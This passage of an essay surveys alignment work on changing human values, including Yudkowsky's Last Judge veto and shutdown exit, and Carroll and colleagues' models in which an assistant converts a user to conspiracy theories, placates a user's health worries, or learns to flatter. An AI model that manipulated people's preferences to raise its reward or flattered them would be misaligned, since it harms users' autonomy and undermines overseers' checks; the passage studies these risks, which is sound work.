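He imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Other white Americans would be horrified that the federal government had forced abolition on every state. Even most abolitionists would be disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to such marriages. If the Americans of 1800 had held a veto, they might have prevented changes that hardly anyone now regrets.

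Yudkowsky concludes that something in humanity's distant future is guaranteed to horrify us, however well things go, because things will get better. He deliberately picks repellent examples, suggesting that people might abandon private property, upload everyone's mind to a computer with or without their consent, or legalize rape.

The argument shows that people can be horrified by an improvement, but not that they are usually wrong to be horrified. A German of 1800 who saw the death camps of 1943 would also have been horrified, and should have vetoed them if he could. The argument also relies on our being sure that America in 2000 was right about slavery and marriage, but every generation is sure of its own views, which is the charge of Whiggishness again. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply, using Taylor's test, that white Americans gave up particular errors about black people and could return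 to them only by forgetting what they had learned. But nobody can yet say which side would be making the error about private property or compulsory uploading.

Whether America in 1800 would have accepted the year 2000 depends on which of its people held the veto, because it was not a single earlier self. It included enslaved people, few of whom would have vetoed abolition.

### The Last Judge

One way to use the veto sparingly is to give it to a single person. The programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the outcome and returns one bit, 1 to let the AI proceed or 0 to stop it. Yudkowsky raises the idea but doesn't commit to it.

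In its favour, he says that good intentions don't prevent mistakes, and that nobody should trust anything until they see that it works better than they do. He also says programmers may refuse to take part in something they reject, but have no right to adjust the AI's conclusions to suit themselves, since that would be taking over the world. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they say no before the AI starts, he thinks humanity will be no worse off than before, although someone more careless might build a lethal AI in the meantime.

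Yudkowsky's case against the Last Judge rests on the argument about 1800 and a worry about temptation. To find rules for himself, he often asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He wouldn't want them to look at the result and learn that everyone eventually becomes an atheist, because they might then interfere. He would rather they kept believing that Islam would triumph and left the AI alone, and his method commits him to following the same advice.

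Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge is needed. He thinks, without being sure, that a better theory of safe AI will settle this, and he says the problem deserves its own essay, which he may not have time to write. Yet he relies on the judge quite heavily elsewhere in the paper. When a reader worries that a majority of extrapolated people might vote to oppress a minority, he grants that this could happen but replies that the outcome must first pass the Last Judge or whatever check the theory calls for. If the judge is the main protection for minorities, it is awkward to leave open whether there will be one.

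### What one bit can do

A one-bit verdict is enough to stop a catastrophe that the judge can recognise. If the AI has misunderstood its task and is about to turn the planet into paperclips, the judge needs very little moral philosophy to return a 0.

A yes-or-no verdict is not enough to correct an outcome. A judge who likes everything about the future except that people have given up private property has to accept or refuse the whole. Swedish members of parliament who wanted only the abortion right faced a similar choice, but they could explain their reasons in the chamber. Programmers who receive a 0 can't tell whether the AI is broken or the judge is old-fashioned, so they don't know whether to repair the AI or find another judge. If the judge told them his reasons, they could fix the fault, but they could also start designing the future to please him.

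The programmers could do some of this even without hearing the Last Judge's reasons, by making changes and asking again. Yudkowsky would let them try at most about three definitions of what humanity wants. He puts their influence at 1.6 bits, enough to pick one of three possibilities. Sixteen tries would give them four bits, and he thinks anyone who needs more than three tries is incompetent. Without such a limit, a judge who can only say yes or no could choose the future by rejecting every other option.

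Whoever appoints the judge partly settles the answer, because the earlier self's standards shape the appointment before the judge has reviewed anything. Yudkowsky wants someone tolerant because a good future will contain shocking things. But a judge who would accept anything is no safeguard, and the verdict of a slightly less tolerant one depends on where his tolerance ends. In 1800, for example, a committee of white Americans looking for a broad-minded man might have chosen one who could see both sides of the slavery question.

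Yudkowsky gives an example of what this judge might face. In it, the AI follows each individual's extrapolated wishes separately, including those of babies. A six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary human adult, so the AI might turn babies into strange superintelligent infants. The judge would see weeping parents, read wise philosophical justifications for what had happened to their children, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but he admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

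### Whether shock is evidence

If every future, good or bad, shocks the judge in some way, he can't tell good from bad by whether he is shocked. He has to consider how badly a future shocks him and what about it is shocking.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of good outcomes and 80% of bad ones would shock him severely. If he thought beforehand that good and bad outcomes were equally likely, a severe shock should leave him 80% confident that the outcome is bad. If he trusted the process enough to be 95% confident of a good outcome, the same shock should leave him only about 17% confident that it is bad. The more reason the earlier self had to approve of the process, the less his horror should convince him that the result is bad. Even at 17%, he might still return a 0, because wrongly approving the outcome is permanent, while wrongly rejecting it may only mean trying again.

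In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky returns to the subject of shock, saying that Benjamin Franklin, if brought to the early twenty-first century, might agree that life had improved and still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A successful future would discomfort us in the same way. But he also calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs. Most possible changes make things worse, so very few of the things that might shock us would be improvements. This is a useful correction to the argument about 1800, which on its own could make a judge ashamed of ever objecting.

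### What looking could do to the judge

The essay also describes how Yudkowsky tried to shock himself by inventing a better world in which he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. For example, people in this world don't discuss science in public, for the same reason that nobody gives away the ending of a film. He had always loved the idea of science as public knowledge, but as he filled in the details he began to think that getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea, and he had to try hard to resist the world's appeal. He suspects that people shouldn't picture a better future in too much detail.

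Yudkowsky had only his own imagination to resist, but a Last Judge would see a world produced by something much cleverer than the judge, along with its inhabitants' best arguments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment that Yudkowsky edited with others, warns that the simulated future could contain things that directly take over the mind of anyone who looks.

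If the judge sees only the surface of the future, he is like the American of 1800 watching MTV, and his horror is weak evidence that the future is bad. If he studies it long enough to understand why its people live as they do, he may come to agree with them, and then he no longer speaks for the present. Something like Shulman's test might help. The programmers could show him several futures, including some they know to be terrible, each with the most persuasive defence the AI can write. If he approves of all of them, his approval of the real one is very weak evidence that it is good. The test would be risky, because the defences might change his values so much that the programmers would need a new judge.

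### The built-in exit

Yudkowsky's AI can also stop without a judge. If extrapolated people would not want their wishes carried out, the AI replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down in an orderly way. This follows from its whole task, which is to do what extrapolated people want, rather than from a separate clause. It would also search for future regrets and change course before anyone felt them.

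The exit protects later selves, because their wishes open it. Present people's objections count only as far as they survive the extrapolation. Suppose the design were applied to America in 1800, and that the slaveholders, with more knowledge and less self-deception, would have come to see slavery as a crime. Their extrapolated selves would approve of abolition, so the exit would stay shut despite the actual slaveholders' horror. Most readers will be glad of that. But the exit would also stay shut if the extrapolation went wrong and produced people who were cruel and pleased with themselves, because they would approve of the outcome too.

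The Last Judge hasn't been through the extrapolation, so he might catch the cruel one, but he might also block abolition. An AI with only the judge gives the earlier selves a veto, while the exit alone gives the later selves authority. A design with both comes close to two-sided endorsement, between a predicted later self and one appointed person who speaks for everybody. Like the two Swedish votes, both checks come before anyone has lived with the change. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers must at some point make their last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion.

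Even then, he says that the AI would have no moral authority, that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it, and that people should develop their own philosophies instead of asking it for one. Once people are wise enough to choose what they would want on reflection, their direct votes could replace the AI's predictions. The later self would then be real rather than predicted, though the AI may already have made many changes based on its predictions.

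### Later versions of the veto

Arbital presents coherent extrapolated volition as a target for a second powerful AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate danger. It illustrates the Last Judge's tradeoff with ancient Greek programmers, whose first instinct would be to give an AI their own values, including glorious death in battle. If they are wise enough to build an AI that extrapolates their values instead, they must still decide whether to check its plans. If they look, they may be appalled that nobody dies gloriously and override it. If they refuse to look and have made a design mistake, the AI may turn their world into paperclips.

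The article keeps the option of a single person who returns a 1 or a 0, and adds that if the answer is 0, no other information should reach the programmers. To guarantee this, the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if he answers 0. That would stop him from steering the programmers, but it would also make him a worse judge than the one in the 2004 paper, because his life would depend on saying yes.

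Arbital offers another check, in case 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would approve of creating artificial people and enslaving them. The AI would first work out what everyone would want. It would then work out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions, and use this only to approve or reject the first result. If the answer was no, it would extrapolate everyone again but leave out any part of a person that, given unchecked power, wouldn't care about others. The contributors' extrapolated selves would vote on this version too, and if they rejected it, the AI would shut down. Since there are three possible results, the contributors would have at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as with Yudkowsky's three tries.

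Anyone who expects an outside veto may shape a proposal to barely avoid it. The AI is therefore supposed to delete from its model of humanity any concern about the veto. It is also supposed to delete the contributors' thoughts about whether they would do better under the fallback, so that they ask only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow.

The earlier self no longer holds the veto, because extrapolated versions of the contributors cast the votes. The real contributors might find that verdict as alien as the outcome itself. The change makes sense if the main danger is temptation, since the real programmers never see anything they could be tempted to override. If the danger is that extrapolation itself goes wrong, extrapolating a smaller group doesn't help much.

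Thomas Cederborg makes this objection in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, where he takes the judge to be an extrapolated person. In his example, the designers mean to extrapolate Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so they extrapolate something closely related to Steve that isn't human. It is intelligent enough to see exactly what has happened, and because it knows it isn't human, it feels uncomfortable vetoing a human project and allows a terrible outcome. Steve would have objected if he had understood, but he doesn't, and the AI has no reason to regard any of this as an error.

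Cederborg argues that one natural remedy, requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of how the designers extrapolated him, could make things worse. A hypothetical judge named Dave would approve of any procedure that produces Dave. The requirement favours minds like his and screens out those who can see a flawed assumption in the procedure. If the AI's goal relies on the same assumption, the requirement has removed the judges most likely to stop the AI.

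Cederborg also raises a practical problem that applies equally to a living judge. If the judge keeps refusing, sensible people may decide the check is faulty and switch it off, especially if they fear a rival is about to launch something worse. He doesn't oppose having a judge, but he compares one to a seat belt, which is worth wearing unless the driver believes it makes crashes harmless.

### Whose wishes the AI would extrapolate

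The earlier generation also decides whose wishes count. Arbital proposes extrapolating only living human beings. It leaves out animals because including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, extrapolated humans will realise this and include them. The article acknowledges that the same argument could support extrapolating only the contributors. It answers mostly on political grounds. Living people can protest or withdraw their support if they are left out, but animals and the dead can't. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that people might agree on without much argument.

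Young children and uncontacted tribes can't protest either, but the article includes them, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. People who haven't been born will be present too, but they have no minds yet for the AI to extrapolate, so their interests depend on what living people would want for them. A commenter on the page noted that others might want to give weight to future generations, or to everyone who has ever lived, and doubted that any of these boundaries was obvious enough to prevent a fight.

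In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a criticism from Cederborg about how the AI might combine people's wishes. In one model, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, delegates negotiate on behalf of different views, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that an ordinary person values a good future at 1 and this hell at −100. For that person, failing to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. The other 99% would therefore do better to give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to hurt them.

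Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject that starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to carry out coherent extrapolated volition, and that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it. A living Last Judge would probably have refused a future run for the benefit of that 1%, but the extrapolated delegates might have accepted it because each would have preferred the bargain to the risk of the dictator.

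## Eight rules applied to one person whose preferences an AI can change

An AI can face a conflict between earlier and later selves even when it serves only one person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore this and order her fast food. So far the case resembles the young Russian's promise, but Alice's assistant can help to cause the change in her, whereas the Russian's wife only had to respond to a change in her husband. If the assistant's makers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up eating badly, feeling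 no guilt and liking her assistant, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

Carroll and colleagues express eight rules for such an assistant mathematically and work out what it would do under each in a few small examples. They assume that the AI knows every self the person could become, what each one wants and how each comes about. No real AI knows this, but the assumption is useful because any remaining disagreement between the rules can't be due to ignorance of what the person wants.

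### A decision process in which the person changes

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. For a heating system, the states might be room temperatures, and the actions might be to heat or not to heat. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. A reward function gives each step a number, which might be high when the room is comfortable and lower when the heating burns a lot of gas. A *policy* specifies which action to take in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*.

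The heating system's reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and call the resulting model a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. A cognitive state includes the person's values, beliefs, moods, and anything else that affects how they would rate an action. The AI's actions can change this state, just as heating changes the room. Each reward function scores every action at every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober man can have views about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

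Someone has to decide which self scores each step, even under the seemingly simpler approach of keeping the ordinary process and counting the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world. Using the self who is present at the time is the obvious choice, but it is one of the eight rules and has its own problems.

A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every self the person could become. If all the selves rank the same policy first, the AI can follow it, but otherwise someone has to choose whose scores count.

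### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he stays as he naturally is, or goes back to being so. The two Bobs score the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
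| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want to see the theories, including at times when he has become a conspiracy theorist, and converted Bob wants to see them, including at times when he has gone back to normal. So it is unclear what the AI should do.

Suppose the AI acts in three steps. *Initial reward* scores all three steps by the person's preferences at the start, *final reward* scores them all by the person's preferences at the end, and *real-time reward* scores each step by the person's preferences when the AI takes it.

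| Rule | Do nothing three times | Show theories three times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward, Bob starts natural | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Initial reward, Bob starts converted | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Final reward, Bob starts natural | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Real-time reward, Bob starts natural | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

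No mixture of the two actions beats the better column in any row.

Under real-time reward, converting Bob lowers the score at first and raises it later. Natural Bob scores the first step −100, and converted Bob scores every later step 100. With a horizon of one step, doing nothing wins by 10 to −100, and with two steps it wins by 20 to 0. With three, converting him wins by 100 to 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader class of cases where an AI can make a one-way change to a person. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

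Final reward gives the later self the final say, and here the AI can choose which later self will judge it. That takes fewer than three steps. After the AI shows Bob one conspiracy theory, he gives 100 to an action he would have scored −100 a moment earlier.

Initial reward protects natural Bob only because the AI learned his preferences before he was converted. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the same rule keeps him one. If some chance event then brought him back to his senses, the AI would convert him again, against his current wishes. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because converted Bob will ask for more of the same. The authors call this *reward lock-in*. The rule favors whatever values Bob held when the learning began, and that timing doesn't make them better than the values he holds at other times.

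A defender of real-time reward might say that converting Bob is correct because the scores show how much each Bob minds, and if natural Bob minded more, he should have given a lower score. But the score he needs to prevent his conversion depends on how long the AI operates. It must be below −170 for three steps and below −8,900 for a hundred. If natural Bob may lower his score for this reason, converted Bob may raise his in reply, and neither has a reason to stop. The defence also assumes that 100 from one Bob is worth the same as 100 from the other, which is the problem Pettigrew had with Aneri's two careers.

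Carroll and colleagues compared these rules with the training methods of 2024. Some recommender systems learned by trial and error to maximise clicks. The clicks came from users as they were at the time, so this was in effect real-time reward. Companies trained chatbots on people's judgements of answers they had already read. This resembles final reward, and the researchers suggest that it may help explain why chatbots flattered people. Learning someone's preferences once and then optimising for them resembles initial reward. The comparisons are simplified, and the paper includes no experiments on real users, so it shows what these methods could encourage rather than how much influence they had.

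### Derek becomes a poet

Initial reward can give the AI a reason to change someone, even though only the person's starting preferences count. An example adapted from Parfit shows this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it.

By the initial Derek's scores, the AI should turn him into a poet and keep him one, because that is what he wanted most. The Derek who has to write the poems scores every step −10. The AI can't give him the life he asked for without turning him into someone who dislikes it, even though it hasn't tried to change what he wants. The paper points out that in examples like this, initial reward gives the same recommendation however miserable the later self is.

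Here the earlier self approves of the change and the later self doesn't. This combination seemed fairly harmless for the man who toughened up, because he could start changing again without anyone's permission. Derek can't do that as easily, because his assistant keeps encouraging him at every step. An earlier-self veto would only let the first Derek block changes he disliked, whereas initial reward also has the AI carry out the first Derek's plans after his values have changed.

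Final reward gives an even stranger result for Derek. Under this rule, the AI should push him to write poetry until the last step and then stop. If it kept pushing, he would judge the whole period as an unhappy poet. Stopping restores his longing to be a poet, so he gives the highest rating to years he hated at the time. Real-time reward correctly leaves Derek alone, although it would convert Bob.

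### Four attempts to limit influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences change under an AI's policy with how they would have changed if the AI had done nothing. Two of their rules use this comparison directly.

*Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step without the AI. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Without the AI, he would be natural Bob from the second step on, so converted Bob scores the first step and natural Bob scores the other two. The highest-scoring plan is to show him one more theory and then stop, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. This plan frees him from lock-in. But Derek would go on longing to be a poet without the AI, so the rule still has the AI push him into poetry. The rule also gives an AI no credit for helping someone develop better values than they would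 have developed alone.

*Constrained real-time reward* goes further and allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. Among these it picks the one with the most real-time reward. In all five of the paper's worked examples, that policy is to do nothing or to follow whatever the authors treat as the default. No tutor or therapist could work under this rule, since people go to a therapist partly to change how they feel about things.

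Under *myopic reward*, the AI considers only the next step, so it never gives up reward now to make someone easier to please later. It leaves natural Bob alone, but it keeps showing theories to a Bob who is already converted. It also favors clickbait, because it ignores that a misleading headline will later lose the site some of its readers' trust. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. But an AI that looks further ahead can also discover slower kinds of influence, such as getting people into the habit of watching compulsively, so no horizon prevents every kind of harmful influence.

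Finally, *privileged reward* treats one self as the right one and uses that self's preferences to score everything. The paper puts coherent extrapolated volition here because it uses the preferences of our extrapolated selves. It finds nothing wrong with the rule if the right self is chosen, but its model provides no way to identify that self. The AI leaves Bob in peace if it privileges his natural self but fills his days with conspiracies if it privileges his converted self. Carrying out the wishes of even a well-chosen self may cause that self to disappear, as happens when the AI privileges the Derek who wants to be a poet.

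### Requiring every self to agree

The eighth rule, *ParetoUD*, combines two conditions and doesn't choose between the selves. The first is that a policy must be *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every self the person could become scores it at least as high as the AI doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes, so the second condition, Pareto efficiency, prevents the AI from settling for it when something better is available. The AI can't choose a policy if another that passes is preferred by at least one self and liked less by none.

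Only inaction passes in Bob's case. If the AI shows him theories on *k* of the three steps, natural Bob's total is 30 − 110*k*. This is less than the 30 he gets from inaction whenever *k* is above zero, so he blocks showing him any theories. Converted Bob's total is 200*k* − 300, so he gives inaction −300, his lowest possible total. But he can't block inaction, because it is the standard of comparison.

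ParetoUD is the formal counterpart of two-sided endorsement, but it counts the preferences of every self the person could become, including those who will never exist if the AI follows the policy. If an AI tutor could turn a pupil into someone who loathes being taught, that possible self could block lessons that every other version of her wants, even if the tutor would never make her that way. This makes freezing more likely than it would be with only two selves.

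The other difference is that changes that happen without the AI need nobody's approval. If Bob starts out converted, the AI does nothing and he returns to normal, although converted Bob objects as strongly as he can. Most people will be glad of this. But if Bob had been drifting towards conspiracy theories on his own, and his natural self would have welcomed help resisting them, converted Bob could have blocked that help.

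Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call ParetoUD "highly conservative" and expect it to often recommend inaction in practice. They also write that inaction always satisfies the rule, which is a slight overstatement. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but the efficiency condition excludes it whenever the selves can agree on an improvement.

One of the paper's examples suggests that ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. His daily score has one part for missing his target and one for worrying about it, and at the start it is −1. The original Charlie would score drinking two units at 0, so he favours the plan. The anxious Charlie also prefers two units to one, and his anxiety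 doesn't affect the comparison because he would be anxious either way. Since every possible Charlie approves, under ParetoUD the AI goes ahead, and Charlie's daily score falls to −5.

The paper describes the rule as guaranteeing that no self comes to harm. This is true in that no self scores the policy below inaction. But each self compares two courses of events by his own standards, and none compares being himself with being somebody else. The paper marks this result as hard to assess. Charlie does get the water he wanted, but most people who asked for help to drink more water would complain if they also got an anxiety problem.

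### The same numbers in a different story

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she is energetic and rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired.

These are Bob's numbers. Nudging corresponds to showing conspiracy theories, and energetic Diana corresponds to converted Bob. A rule that looks only at the numbers therefore has to treat the two people alike, as the authors' results for each rule confirm:

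| Rule | Bob, starting natural | Diana, starting tired | Derek, wanting to be a poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Push him into poetry |
| Final reward | Convert him | Nudge her | Push, then stop at the last step |
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Nudge her | Do nothing |
| Natural-shifts reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
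| Myopic reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Many people will feel that the AI should leave Bob alone and get Diana to exercise. If they are right, every rule in the table that gives a definite answer is wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, the mathematical structure may not be enough to reveal it. They assume that Diana should exercise, but only for the sake of argument, since it might be paternalistic to keep nudging a tired woman who wants to be left in peace.

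The result depends partly on what the model's description leaves out, as the authors acknowledge. A fuller description would say that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that exercise is good for people. But the authors reply that in an open-ended setting, such as social media, nobody could list every fact that matters and get the right scores from people. Someone could write a rule that treats exercise and conspiracy theories differently, but then that person, not the mathematics, would be deciding which later self to trust.

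This also explains why the scores alone can't settle Nora's case. Bob's numbers would fit her conversion to egoism by the novel and the reverse conversion by the nurse's memoir equally well. To prefer one conversion over the other, we need a view about altruism or a fact about how the books affect their readers.

### What counts as doing nothing

Five of the eight rules leave both natural Bob and tired Diana alone, so it matters what counts as leaving someone alone. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a recommender system has to recommend something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks items by readers' votes would show it by default. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary, since switching to ordinary news would have counted as influence if clickbait had been the default. They still think inaction is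 a useful idea for theory, and that people should be especially careful wherever they can't say what inaction would be.

Even a clear baseline may be a bad one. Kanwal and Tran argue that comparing an AI's effects with what would happen without intervention is a good way to limit manipulation, but not when people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. For an AI that teaches, they suggest the right comparison might be a human tutor. Under that standard, a pupil's growing interest in algebra wouldn't count against the AI if a good tutor would have had the same effect. But choosing the tutor means deciding in advance which changes in the pupil are normal.

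The model also doesn't let people directly express preferences about their own preferences. Bob can score the AI's actions, but not the change from natural Bob to converted Bob. Nor can Diana record that she hates nudges but would like to become someone who exercises. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such scores would help to capture autonomy. These scores would probably distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if her tired self wanted to change and his natural self didn't. They wouldn't be enough by themselves, because converted Bob would also score the change, and he would be glad of it. Under real-time reward, natural Bob's dislike of the change would only lower the total reward, and would be outweighed over a long enough horizon.

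Kanwal and Tran go some way towards filling this gap. They accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose five limits on how they may do it:

- An AI shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- The person should approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- Their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under the baseline.
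- The AI shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should favour keeping their options open.

The second limit lets the final self judge, so it doesn't protect natural Bob, whose converted self will approve of the change. The third limit could protect him, but with the same numbers and allowance it would also stop Diana from becoming energetic. The fourth limit distinguishes the two cases because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a workout doesn't mislead Diana. It relies on accuracy, a fact about the world that the scores leave out. But it doesn't help with Nora, since her novel contained no falsehoods.

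Kanwal and Tran call these limits "meta-preferences", but designers would set them, so natural Bob still couldn't record for himself that he doesn't want to be a conspiracy theorist. They also leave open how to measure the limits and how strict to make them, and they present the framework as a starting point. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the subject from a single user to a society, where the question is how closely AI systems should follow people's values while those values are changing.

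### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The researcher Nora Ammann (not the Nora with the reading list) looks for the missing information in how a change comes about. Her central claim in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI alignment must ensure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. It rests on three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. She defends the same view in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Converting Bob looks like an illegitimate change, and initial reward risks preventing a legitimate one when it holds someone to the preferences they had on the first day.

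Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz but becomes obsessed with it within a few weeks of a recommender system starting to show videos about it. All three end up with the same new value, so if Elsa's change is worse than Daniel's, it must be for some reason other than the value itself.

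Ammann provisionally answers that Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to do any of this. Finley falls somewhere between them. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but a company chose them largely for its own profit, and systems that choose videos this way can make people watch compulsively.

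Ammann's test gives a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, though perhaps not the one people expected. It concerns who controls the process, not whether exercise is better than conspiracy theories. If Diana hired the trainer to get her off the couch on days when she wouldn't feel like it, and can dismiss it whenever she likes, then she is directing the change. Nobody asked Bob whether he wanted to see conspiracy theories. But if Bob had gone looking for them out of curiosity, and Diana's employer had installed the trainer without asking her, his change would look more legitimate than hers.

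It can also be hard to tell whether someone is still able to stop. Elsa may insist that she could leave the cult tomorrow and just doesn't want to. The later Nora would say the same about her reading, and she would probably be right. We can't tell them apart by what they say, so we would have to look at what happens to people who try to stop. If members who lose interest in jazz can leave the cult without trouble, Elsa's claim is more believable.

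The test rules out some changes that both selves would welcome. One of Ammann's readers compared these to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might reasonably want to cross even though she couldn't turn back for a while. Ammann agreed that this was a strong objection and admitted that her standard would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She accepts such losses because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse. That is reasonable when a powerful AI is pressing the button, but less convincing for a private decision like Miserable Martha's, if her medication were hard to stop.

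The distinction also matters when training an AI on people's moral judgements, because people sometimes answer differently at different times. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests weighting some answers more than others when a person has legitimately changed their mind, and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers merely fluctuate.

By Ammann's standard, Nora's egoism is legitimate. She chose the reading list, nobody stopped her from putting the novel down, and she could have gone back to the altruists at any time. So we can't dismiss her later self the way we perhaps can dismiss Elsa. But Ammann deliberately separates how a value came about from whether it is a good one, so the legitimacy of Nora's change doesn't settle her earlier self's complaint, which was about egoism itself.

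## AI assistants that follow a record of past values

An AI assistant could give Nora's earlier self influence over her later self without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the assistant handled Nora's email and payments all year and learned her values from her actions. By December she is an egoist, but the assistant still infers her values mostly from months of donations. It drafts warm replies to charities and reminds her of appeals, and she may give again because that is easier than correcting it. The young Russian at least asked his wife to hold him to his ideals, whereas the altruistic Nora never asked this of the assistant and has influence only because most of its data comes from her.

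An assistant that learned Nora's values in January and never updated them would be following initial reward. One that keeps learning will eventually learn her new values, though it may be slow to do so. If it also influences her, she may change more slowly than she would have on her own.

### A user, an estimate and a moving environment

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (July 2026), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, models this delay mathematically. The model treats a person's values as a point in a space with many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to see how the model works.

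Omar is a manager who learned his job when people at his company criticised each other bluntly. Customs there are getting gentler, and managers who keep up with them get on better. Omar's assistant drafts his messages in the style of his old ones. Let V be how gentle Omar thinks a manager should be, M the assistant's estimate of V, and E the environment, meaning the degree of gentleness that would currently serve him best. At each step:

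- change in M = *l*(V − M)
- change in V = *a*(M − V) + *w*(E − V)

In the first line, the assistant corrects a fraction *l* of its error about Omar. In the second, *a* is how strongly the assistant pulls on him, which happens because he keeps reading and sending messages in his old style. Omar also notices how people react, and *w* is the rate at which he learns from this. The full model adds a pull towards the values of a person's social contacts and some random exploration.

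Suppose the environment E moves 0.01 per step, *w* is 0.1 and *l* is 0.05. In the long run Omar, the estimate and the environment all move at the same speed, a fixed distance apart. The estimate closes a twentieth of its distance from Omar at each step, so it moves 0.01 per step when it is 0.2 behind him. If *a* is zero, Omar stays 0.1 behind the environment, because he closes a tenth of that distance at each step. If *a* is 0.1, the estimate pulls him back by a tenth of the 0.2 between them, or 0.02 per step. He then has to learn 0.03 per step to advance by 0.01, so he stays 0.3 behind the environment.

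The general formula for Omar's lag, which Tomašev and colleagues derive, is *v*(1 + *a*/*l*)/*w*, where *v* is the speed of the environment. Faster updating by the assistant removes most of the damage:

| Pull (*a*) | Assistant's learning rate (*l*) | Omar's distance behind the environment | Estimate's distance behind Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

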